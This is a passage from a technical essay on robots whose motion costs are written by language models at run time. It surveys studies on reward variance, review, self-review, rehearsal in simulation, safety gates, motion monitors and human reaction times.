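One of the real robots did require training. Liang and colleagues could use MuJoCo MPC to plan motion for a real wheeled robot with an arm, but not for their four-legged robot, which needs corrections at a high rate to stay upright. They therefore trained policies in advance to take the terms of a reward as input and produce the movement. When the language model wrote a new reward, they gave its terms to the policy.

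Training a policy in advance restores part of the review, because engineers can watch it walk, sit and hop before any user gives it an instruction, and discard it if it falls. A trained policy also tends to produce movements like those it practiced, so it may be less likely than an optimizer to find a strange solution to a flawed reward. But engineers can only test the policy on rewards they think of. If the language model specifies a combination of height, pitch and foot positions that nobody tried, that combination still goes untested until the robot executes it.

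Legged robots won't always need a training stage, either. Zhang and colleagues later ran MuJoCo's planner directly on real legged robots, with costs written by hand. If a language model wrote those costs instead, the robot would run without anyone having reviewed a reward or a policy.

### Why one good cost says little about the next

A company that ships a trained policy can test it for months, because every customer's robot will run that same policy. But tests of a cost written by a language model apply mainly to that cost, because even the same request can produce a very different formula the next time.

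Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured this variation for training rewards. In one task, an agent in a small grid world has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write several rewards for the task from the same prompt and trained agents on them. The agents' success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward. In a follow-up experiment, differences between the rewards accounted for about 96% of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. A grid world is much simpler than a robot, and Haiku is a small model, so the figure may not carry over, but the results show that a model can write a good reward on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

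The risk adds up over many commands. Suppose 2% of generated costs are flawed, independently of each other. The 2% is purely illustrative, not a measured rate. The probability that 100 commands include at least one flawed cost is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%$$

A household robot that performs 20 tasks a day would reach 100 commands in five days. The probability of harm would be lower than the probability of a flawed cost, because not every flawed cost leads to harm, as Pan and colleagues showed for rewards.

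Comparing a robot that gets a new cost for every command with one that uses a trained policy shows what review contributes. Suppose each cost has a 2% chance of being flawed, as does the policy's reward, and each robot does 100 runs. Both robots average two flawed runs. The trained policy has a 98% chance of no flawed runs and a 2% chance that all 100 are flawed. With a new cost for every command, there is an 87% chance of at least one flawed run, but a 98% chance of no more than five.

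Suppose a review catches nine out of ten flaws. Reviewing the policy once lowers the chance of any flawed run from 2% to 0.2%. Reviewing the costs takes 100 separate reviews and still leaves an 18% chance that at least one flawed cost gets through.

Engineers can measure how often the language model writes flawed costs by testing a sample in advance, but the sample has to be large. To keep the chance of at least one flawed cost in 100 commands below 5%, the rate of flaws has to be below about 0.05%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 different costs with no flaws, written for commands like the ones users will give. A new language model, prompt or robot could change the rate, so the engineers would have to repeat the tests.

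The calculation also assumes that flaws occur independently, but a language model may make the same mistake whenever someone mentions a drawer. Most owners would then encounter fewer flaws than the calculation suggests, while someone who often asks for the drawer would encounter the same one repeatedly. Reusing costs, as CoRAL does for similar tasks, makes the situation more like that of a trained policy, because each reuse adds evidence about the stored cost if someone checks for harm as well as success.

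### Does training-time review work?

Training-time review does catch rewards that fail completely. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote complete training set-ups for simulated robots, including the reward and the conditions that end a run. One system, the coding agent Claude Code using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote set-ups that ran without errors in 27 of 30 trials on three tasks: four-legged walking, humanoid walking and lifting an object. None of the 30 trials produced a successful policy.

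One of its humanoid rewards multiplies the reward for forward speed by two factors, one for staying upright and one for facing the right way. If both factors are 0.3, the robot receives 9% of the reward for its speed. Standing still and upright already earns up to 2.3 per step, and falling, which ends the run early, carries a penalty of 8, so early in training the reward gives little incentive to risk a step. Checking that the code runs would not have revealed the problem, and a run-time cost may get no other check. Training reveals it because the simulated humanoid never learns to walk, and nobody would put that policy on a robot.

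Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a case in which the reward itself looked good. One generated reward for the key-and-door task gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps add up to 1, the most the task gives for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Their software flags any reward that averages more than 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. The language model then receives a warning and revises the reward.

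That test, like Eureka's, depends on a measure of success separate from the reward. A policy that yanks the drawer open would pass because the drawer opens.

The warnings can also be wrong. In a small test with three runs per setting, success on another grid-world task rose from 71% to 100% when Wang, Tang and colleagues removed this detector. They suspect that false alarms had led the language model to spoil rewards that were working. Revision greatly improved results on some tasks, but on a task with lava to avoid, agents trained on revised rewards succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 64% for agents that received no generated reward. In a stricter comparison, where the first drafts came from prompts with the same background information and warnings, none of the six improvements from revision was statistically reliable.

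Students in a Stanford reinforcement learning course had GPT-4o write rewards for a simulated arm, then compared the first drafts with Eureka-style revisions on both safety and success. Their report is dated 2025 but may come from the 2026 course, since it cites a paper from July 2025.

| Task and measure | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding an object: correlation between reward and success | 0.28 | 0.87 |
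| Sliding an object: success rate | 14% | 64% |
| Sliding an object: overly large commands | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Sliding an object: overly abrupt changes of command (jerk violations) | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Picking up and placing an object: success rate | 37% | 52% |
| Picking up and placing an object: jerk violations | 31.8% | 24.4% |

On the sliding task, revision made the reward a much better guide to success, but the motion became more abrupt. On the other task the motion became smoother, so revision doesn't always trade smoothness for a better reward. This student work covered only two simulated tasks and measured commands, not forces or collisions. Still, the sliding task is an example of a review improving what it measured while something else got worse.

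The revised reward that Ma and colleagues print for the object-turning hand may contain a similar oversight. The revision added a penalty for turning the object faster than 0.5 radians per second. As printed, the penalty is largest just above that speed and shrinks as the object turns faster:

$$\text{penalty} = e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} \quad \text{for } \omega > 0.5$$

Here ω is the speed of rotation. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.01 at 1.5 radians per second, so a policy can avoid nearly all of it by spinning the object faster. A score that counts only successful turns gives GPT-4 little feedback that would help it correct this. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that each term added to guide learning also gives the policy something new to exploit.

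People can notice what the score leaves out if they look for it. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting policy was somewhat slower but had a safer, more stable gait, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the policy from the automatic search.

### Reviews in simulation and on hardware

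In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a review in simulation predicts behavior on a real robot. They point out that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that keeps the highest-scoring reward therefore tends to favor rewards without safety terms, so the review helps select the flaw.

Each policy had to make a real four-legged robot walk along a 5-meter track. The policy from the plain Eureka search didn't move it forward at all. When GPT-4 was asked to include terms for safety and smoothness in the reward, the resulting policy moved the robot 4.17 meters on average. Both policies trained without random variation in the simulated physics, so the reward probably explains most of the difference. Adding suitable variation in friction, mass and other properties raised the average distance to 4.64 meters.

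The reward with the safety terms had passed its review, but policies trained with it still failed when the training conditions changed. In two further experiments, Ma and colleagues kept that reward but gave GPT-4 less information about which physical variations were reasonable. In each experiment, 15 of the 16 policies moved the real robot in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors.

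The team couldn't tell from simulation which policies would work best, so they tried them all on the real robot, in a laboratory, on a short track, with people who expected failures. When a cost is used in training, there is time for such a test before anyone relies on the policy. With a run-time cost, the equivalent test would have to happen after every instruction, before the robot moves.

Some review is possible without training or hardware. Sun and colleagues test a revised reward on recorded motions that someone has already labeled as successes or failures. The reward passes if its average per step, $\bar r$, is higher for every success than for any failure:

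$$\min_{\text{successes}} \bar r > \max_{\text{failures}} \bar r$$

In practice, a reward passes if it ranks a large enough share of the motions correctly. The test takes little computing, so a system could in principle apply it to a run-time cost before the robot moves.

The test's main weakness is that it detects a harm only if the labels already reflect it. In the drawer example, the yank and the steady pull both score better than leaving the drawer shut, so the cost passes if both are labeled successes. If someone has labeled the yank a failure, the cost fails, as it should. The test also needs recordings of the task. CARD collects these from its first round of training, but a robot with a new instruction may not have them.

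### The case for writing costs at run time

Without a training stage, a user who finds the arm too fast can ask for a slower motion and see the result within about a minute. With Text2Reward, the same complaint means training another policy. In the study by Liang and colleagues, successful sessions on new tasks took an average of 1.9 exchanges with the best-performing model. For flaws that are easy to see and do no lasting damage, quick correction may be more useful than a long review that misses them.

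A bad cost also affects only one robot and one command, while a flaw in a trained policy affects every robot that runs it. But the correction may also last for only one command. If the next instruction produces a new cost, the language model has to apply the user's earlier request for slower motion again. Liang and colleagues note that a model can lose earlier feedback once the conversation exceeds the amount of text it can process.

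The people in these studies didn't read the costs. Liang and colleagues told their users to comment on the robot's behavior and not on the code, and the people who gave feedback in Text2Reward saw only videos and learning curves. Perhaps the strongest argument that review could catch a flaw is that a person can read a cost, since ten or fifteen lines of code, often with comments, are far easier to inspect than the millions of numbers in a neural network.

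Experts who did read the code might catch some kinds of flaws more easily than other kinds. Because GPT-4 could greatly improve rewards that human experts had written, Ma and colleagues suggested that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them into a reward. If so, a reader would be more likely to notice that a cost ignores the cup than that its speed weight is ten times too small.

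Errors in the logic can be even harder to see. Liang and colleagues print a short program that their language model wrote for passing an apple from one arm to the other. It sets a target 0.25 m above the apple's starting position, then waits until the apple's height is at least 0.25 m. The two heights agree only if the apple starts at height zero. If the simulator measures height from the floor and the apple lies on a table 0.7 m high, the wait ends before the arm has lifted anything. If it measures from the tabletop, the difference is a few centimeters and probably harmless. To tell which is the case, even a careful reader would need to know where the simulator puts zero, which these lines don't show.

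## Which checks remain before and during the motion, and what do they miss?

Software can refuse some dangerous commands, such as throwing a knife at somebody, before a language model writes any code, because the danger is clear from the command itself. But a flawed cost can turn a harmless command like "open the drawer" into a violent motion. Catching that requires a check on the cost or on the motion it produces.

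### Gates for instructions and plans

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which screens each instruction before the robot starts planning. A language model checks the task, the surroundings and the available facts about the person for hazards. The check covers injury, psychological harm, the robot's limits, and dangers that remain after the task, such as an object someone could trip over. Software then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. Fixed rules determine whether the system authorizes the command, rejects it or requests more information.

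In a test on 230 written commands, SafeGate authorized 77 of the 83 safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Even with no errors in those 100 cases, the true error rate on similar unsafe commands could be as high as 3%. GPT-4o on its own also blocked every unsafe command, but it authorized only 43 of the safe ones. Two earlier systems authorized 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands.

SafeGate also checks the plan by stepping through its list of actions and tracking facts such as where objects are, how close people are and whether a door is open. During execution, it checks its safety conditions again before and after each action. The tracked facts don't include the hand's speed or the force it applies, and SafeGate never inspects a cost. If a flawed cost makes the robot yank a drawer open, SafeGate doesn't check again until the action is over. Obi and colleagues also tried the system on a real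 robot but report only qualitative results.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They argue that no single check can cover both bad decisions and dangerous movements, so a robot needs two gates outside the models that control it. A decision gate screens plans, and an action gate changes or blocks motion commands. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it is still holding the pan. With both gates, the robot could slow down, keep 1 m from the child instead of 0.3 m, and put the pan down somewhere else.

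This is a position paper without trials. Neither gate examines the cost, although the design would leave room for a module that does.

### The model reviews its own cost

In Lu and colleagues' Objectives as Policies, the language model that writes a cost also reviews it once before anything runs. The model drafts a program that lists the stages of a task, with cost terms and completion conditions for each, and it briefly explains how each stage could fail. It then checks whether each stage can start from the state in which the previous one ends, whether any objectives conflict, and whether the robot could make the required grasps and contacts. Because the model also has the position of every object in the scene, it could in principle detect an error like the mismatched heights in the program for passing an apple.

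Lu and colleagues tested self-review in simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. The four tasks were placing an eraser on a box and releasing it, grasping and tilting a cup, pushing a box directly, and pushing the box with the eraser. The model wrote ten programs for each. Without self-review, 20 of the 40 programs (50%) succeeded on the first run, and with it 26 did (65%). All of the improvement came from placing the eraser (from 6 successes to 9) and pushing the box directly (from 4 to 7).

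A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five if self-review had no effect. But self-review also raised success from 20% to 35% when the model worked without the fixed library of cost terms, so the benefit is probably real. The library helped more, adding 30 percentage points with or without self-review. It prevents some mistakes, such as mixing units within a formula, but it doesn't check a cost.

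Lu and colleagues also used the same 2026 model to run Language to Rewards, which has neither self-review nor simulated feedback. It succeeded in 11 of 40 runs (27.5%), so using a much stronger model than the original GPT-4 didn't make up for the simpler design. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the missing checks from the effect of the system's menu, which has fewer terms for contact and no stages.

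Self-review is probably best at finding contradictions within a program. Lu and colleagues suggest that it can't catch failures that appear only during execution, such as a slipping grasp. It is also likely to miss omissions, because a model that left a cup out of the cost may leave it out of the review too. Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than expected. Kim and colleagues warn that models from different developers can share training data and so may fail in the same cases.

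*REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends Language to Rewards to long tasks, such as finding an apple in a kitchen, and adds another form of review. A language model acts as a verifier and removes any plan step or reward term that the task doesn't need. Without the verifier, the average completion rate on eight simulated tasks fell from 86% to about 67%. However, the verifier doesn't look for missing steps or terms. It might even make a motion rougher by removing a term that keeps the robot's hand slow, because the robot can open a drawer without that term.

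### Rehearsal in simulation

After the review, Lu and colleagues' system runs the program in a digital twin that it builds from camera images. If the robot fails, the model receives the program, six snapshots of the run, the positions of objects, contact measurements and the size of each residual. It then revises the program for another attempt. The table shows the share of programs that had succeeded after each round of feedback.

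| Rounds of simulated feedback | Without self-review | With self-review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 97.5% |

After two rounds, self-review no longer made a difference, so the rehearsals seem to catch most of what the review catches. They also reveal physical problems that the review can't.

One round of revision may not be enough, as the case of the eraser that the robot didn't release shows. After the first failed run, the model revised the program but kept the "object held" term in the last stage. It removed the term only after the next run also failed. Self-review is meant to find this kind of conflict, but this program probably hadn't gone through it, because every reviewed program for this task succeeded after at most one round.

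A rehearsal can only catch what its success test covers. For the pushing task, the box had to move at least 6 cm in the right direction through direct contact. The test doesn't cap the distance or limit the force, so a shove that sends the box across the table would pass. The snapshots include contact measurements that might reveal the shove, but the model receives them only after a failure, so a program that passes with a violent shove goes straight to the robot. A program that never passes also reaches the robot, because the system executes the latest version when the rounds of feedback run out.

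Even after a successful rehearsal, only 32 of 40 runs on the real arm succeeded. The arm succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the objects were close to their simulated positions and 15 of 20 when they were farther away. The simulator predicted a stable grasp on a 3D-printed cup, but the real cup slipped. The simulator also treats every object as rigid, so a rehearsal couldn't show the gripper crushing a soft one.

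The planner and the rehearsal use slightly different versions of the simulator, which might expose some errors in how contact is modeled. But both rely on the same estimates of shape, mass and friction, so the rehearsal repeats any mistake in them.

In REPLAN, the real robot carries out exactly the motion that succeeded in simulation. Lu and colleagues' robot replans every 80 milliseconds, so its real motion can differ from the rehearsed one. With an exact replay, software could measure every speed and force in advance, but the robot can't adapt if an object has moved.

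Skreta and colleagues found that the planner often produced actions that "would not be deemed safe in a lab", and they added more terms to the cost to meet their safety constraints. They don't describe the actions, but this is one of the few reports from work with a real robot that a planner of this kind produced dangerous motion. Their system already checked each motion for success in simulation.

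### Penalties that apply to every task

Lu and colleagues add penalties to every stage for abrupt commands, joint speed, contact force and disturbed objects, which shows they were unwilling to leave these hazards to the language model. Yu and colleagues added a regularization term with similar penalties for their real arm. The planner applies these penalties to the motions it simulates, so no one has to inspect the cost, and the penalties add no delay before the robot moves.

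Because these penalties are soft, whether they hold depends on the size of the model's own terms. Beyond a tolerance, the penalty for missing a target at the end of the planned motion is

$$w\left(\frac{r-\tau}{s}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the error, τ the tolerance and *s* a scale that removes the units. In an illustrative case, the weight is 1, the scale is 10 cm, and a hard shove would bring a box to its target at a force penalty of 4. If the box is 15 cm beyond the tolerance, the shove reduces the error term by 2.25, which is less than the penalty, so the planner leaves the box alone or looks for a gentler push. If the box is 30 cm beyond, the shove reduces the error term by 9, and the planner accepts the penalty. The same penalty therefore prevents the hard shove only when the box is close enough to its target.

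The penalty on disturbed objects also depends on the model's list of objects to move. If the model lists a cup by mistake, the penalty doesn't apply when the arm knocks it aside. The planner can only penalize contact with things in the simulation. If someone reaches into the scene and the digital twin doesn't include their hand, hitting it adds nothing to the predicted force. Lu and colleagues report no runs without the standing penalties, so the effect of those penalties on the real arm is unknown.

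Turning a penalty into a constraint would prevent such trades. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a constraint that requires an arm steered remotely by a person to stay a minimum distance from obstacles at every step. Lu and colleagues do set hard limits on the commands and on the gripper's closing force, which can't exceed 25 N, but the force limit doesn't restrict how hard the arm pushes.

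### Why the cost can't serve as an alarm

Once the robot is moving, the cheapest thing to monitor is the cost, since the planner computes it anyway. But this can't reveal exploitation. Suppose an alarm goes off when the total cost of a motion exceeds a threshold δ. To avoid a false alarm during the wanted motion, the threshold has to be at least as high as that motion's cost. Exploitation means that the unwanted motion costs less, so

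$$J_{\text{exploit}} < J_{\text{wanted}} \le \delta$$

and the alarm stays silent. In the drawer example, the steady pull costs 6.7, the yank costs 1.3, and a hand that rests on the handle without pulling costs 20. An alarm set at 10, like Cicek and colleagues' check for persistently high costs, would catch the idle hand and miss the yank.

An alarm for suspiciously low costs would require someone to know the expected cost of the wanted motion, and it would also go off whenever the planner found a genuinely better motion. Comparing the predicted and actual costs doesn't help either, because the two agree when a yank succeeds.

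A useful monitor has to measure something that the flawed cost omits or underweights, such as speed, force or the distance to people. If the drawer travels 30 cm, the hand averages 0.75 m/s during the yank and 0.15 m/s during the two-second pull. An alarm set at 0.3 m/s would go off during the yank but not the pull. Someone still has to choose what to measure and where to set the limit, and a speed alarm wouldn't go off if a slow-moving hand crushed a cup.

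### Monitoring the motion

A safety filter checks the motion and can also change it. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes one for mobile robots whose task planner ignores safety. The filter predicts the path that the planner's next command would produce. If that path keeps a large enough safety margin, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safer one. The filter works regardless of which cost produced the command. But its rules come partly from spoken or written instructions, so they can have gaps for the same reason costs do.

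*Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) also points out that if the planner's simulation leaves out the filter, the filter may change the planned commands and make the real motion differ from the simulated one. The paper describes planners that avoid this by including the filter in every rollout. An optimizer that does so may also learn where the limits are and choose motions that come as close to them as the cost favors, so the robot has to be safe even when it reaches the limits.

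Many monitors learn from successful runs what normal execution looks like. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines such a monitor as a score *s* that measures how much the robot's observations and actions so far differ from those in successful runs. The monitor raises an alarm at the first moment the score exceeds a threshold:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

In this formula, τ<sub>t</sub> is the record of the run up to time *t*. A lower threshold catches failures earlier but causes more false alarms.

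A cost that a language model has just written has no record of successful runs. Engineers could use the simulated rehearsals instead. But if the robot yanked the drawer open in rehearsal, the monitor would treat the yank as normal and might raise an alarm at a gentle pull.

Models that interpret images need no such record, and they can assess things that are hard to express as a number. REPLAN uses one after a step fails. The planning model generates specific questions about the camera image and summarizes several answers. In one run, the robot couldn't open a microwave. The image model detected a kettle in the way, so the robot moved it first. Without this visual check, the average completion rate fell from 86% to 37.5%.

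The diagnosis can also be wrong. In another run with the kettle, three of five answers named the kettle, but the summary listed a cabinet door as the cause, and the robot never moved the kettle. The larger safety problem is that this check inspects the scene only when the robot has failed or needs information about an object, so it doesn't run when the robot completes its task violently.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) prints a prompt for another image-based monitor that has a similar weakness. The prompt mentions unsafe actions, but it tells the model not to declare a failure unless the robot is unlikely to finish in the allotted time. This makes sense for a slow robot whose partial progress could look like failure, but a yank finishes early, so the monitor could miss it.

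### How much time there is to react

The checks on the instruction, the plan and the cost happen before the robot moves, so they can take as long as the user is willing to wait. Once the robot is moving, a check has to finish in time to prevent harm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a monitor may take so long to diagnose a problem that the collision it is meant to prevent happens first. The survey also describes a learned monitor that responds in less than 100 milliseconds. According to *ReAP* (2026), many image-based monitors rely on models with billions of parameters and need far more computation than lightweight monitors.

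Sensors that measure distance can trigger a stop before contact. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a system that stops an arm when a person enters a danger zone. In the worst case considered, a collision would follow 85.8 milliseconds later, but on average the arm stopped before then. The arm held its position instead of cutting the power, which would have taken about 400 milliseconds. But the measured stopping time began when the system sent its warning, so it doesn't include the time needed to detect the person.

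Force sensors react only after contact. In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), a wheeled robot hit a dummy at 0.22 m/s and took 105 milliseconds to detect the collision. A hand moving at 0.3 m/s that stops within 5 mm of hitting a rigid surface comes to rest in about 33 milliseconds, so a sensor this slow would react after the impact and could only prevent continued pressing.

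Slow detection matters less when the contact is gentle. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) measured reaction times of up to 0.29 seconds for a robot with touch-sensitive skin. The slowest reactions were to weak contacts, which averaged an estimated 60 N, well below the 280 N limit the paper uses.

People are slower than most of these sensors. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button whenever it overshot its target. They took about 0.4 seconds to react when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm/s, where the overshoot was easier to see. By then the arm had traveled 6 cm too far at the slower speed and 10.9 cm too far at the faster one. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people pressed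 a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved toward them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it. Allowing for slow reactions, the estimate was 1.42 seconds.

The table shows how far a hand travels in these times at two speeds. The lower speed is the threshold in Yu and colleagues' regularization term, and the higher is the speed calculated earlier for a reach toward the drawer with that term in place. The distances assume constant speed and leave out braking time.

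| Reaction | Time | Distance at 0.3 m/s | Distance at 1.07 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner computes a new plan (with the same cost) | 0.08 s | 2 cm | 9 cm |
| Force sensing detects a collision | 0.105 s | 3 cm | 11 cm |
| Attentive person stops a familiar motion | 0.25–0.4 s | 8–12 cm | 27–43 cm |
| Person stops an arm that moves the wrong way | 0.53 s | 16 cm | 57 cm |
| Language model revises the cost | about 1 s | 30 cm | 107 cm |
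| Slow person stops an arm that moves the wrong way | 1.42 s | 43 cm | 152 cm |

At the higher speed, the hand covers the 40 cm to the drawer in less than 0.4 seconds, so a person who reacts in 0.53 seconds can't prevent a collision on the way. A cup that the hand knocks off a 70 cm high table reaches the floor in about 0.38 seconds.

Better stop buttons save little time. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured how long people took to move a hand to the button after noticing an error. The average was 0.11 seconds for the best combination of button size and position and 0.17 seconds for the worst. Limiting the robot's speed helps more. For a person with a slow reaction time of 1.42 seconds to stop the arm within 10 cm, it must move at no more than 7 cm/s, which is slower than many users would accept.

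People may also react more slowly to a robot that gets a new cost for every command. The men in Helander and colleagues' experiment had watched the correct motion many times, so any overshoot stood out. Someone watching a robot run a new cost for the first time doesn't know what it will do, and has to decide whether an unfamiliar movement is a mistake or just an odd way of doing the task. Helander and colleagues add that an operator may hesitate if stopping the robot by mistake causes delays.

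Unlike a force limit or a filter, an observer doesn't need anyone to define the harm in advance. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which dancers improvised with robot arms while two team members, each with an emergency stop, had no job but to watch. When an arm replayed the wrong recording and came unexpectedly close to a table, one of the observers stopped it. Few households could assign someone to that job for every command. Observers can also miss strain that isn't visible, since an arm holding a heavy load can look still while one of its motors overheats.
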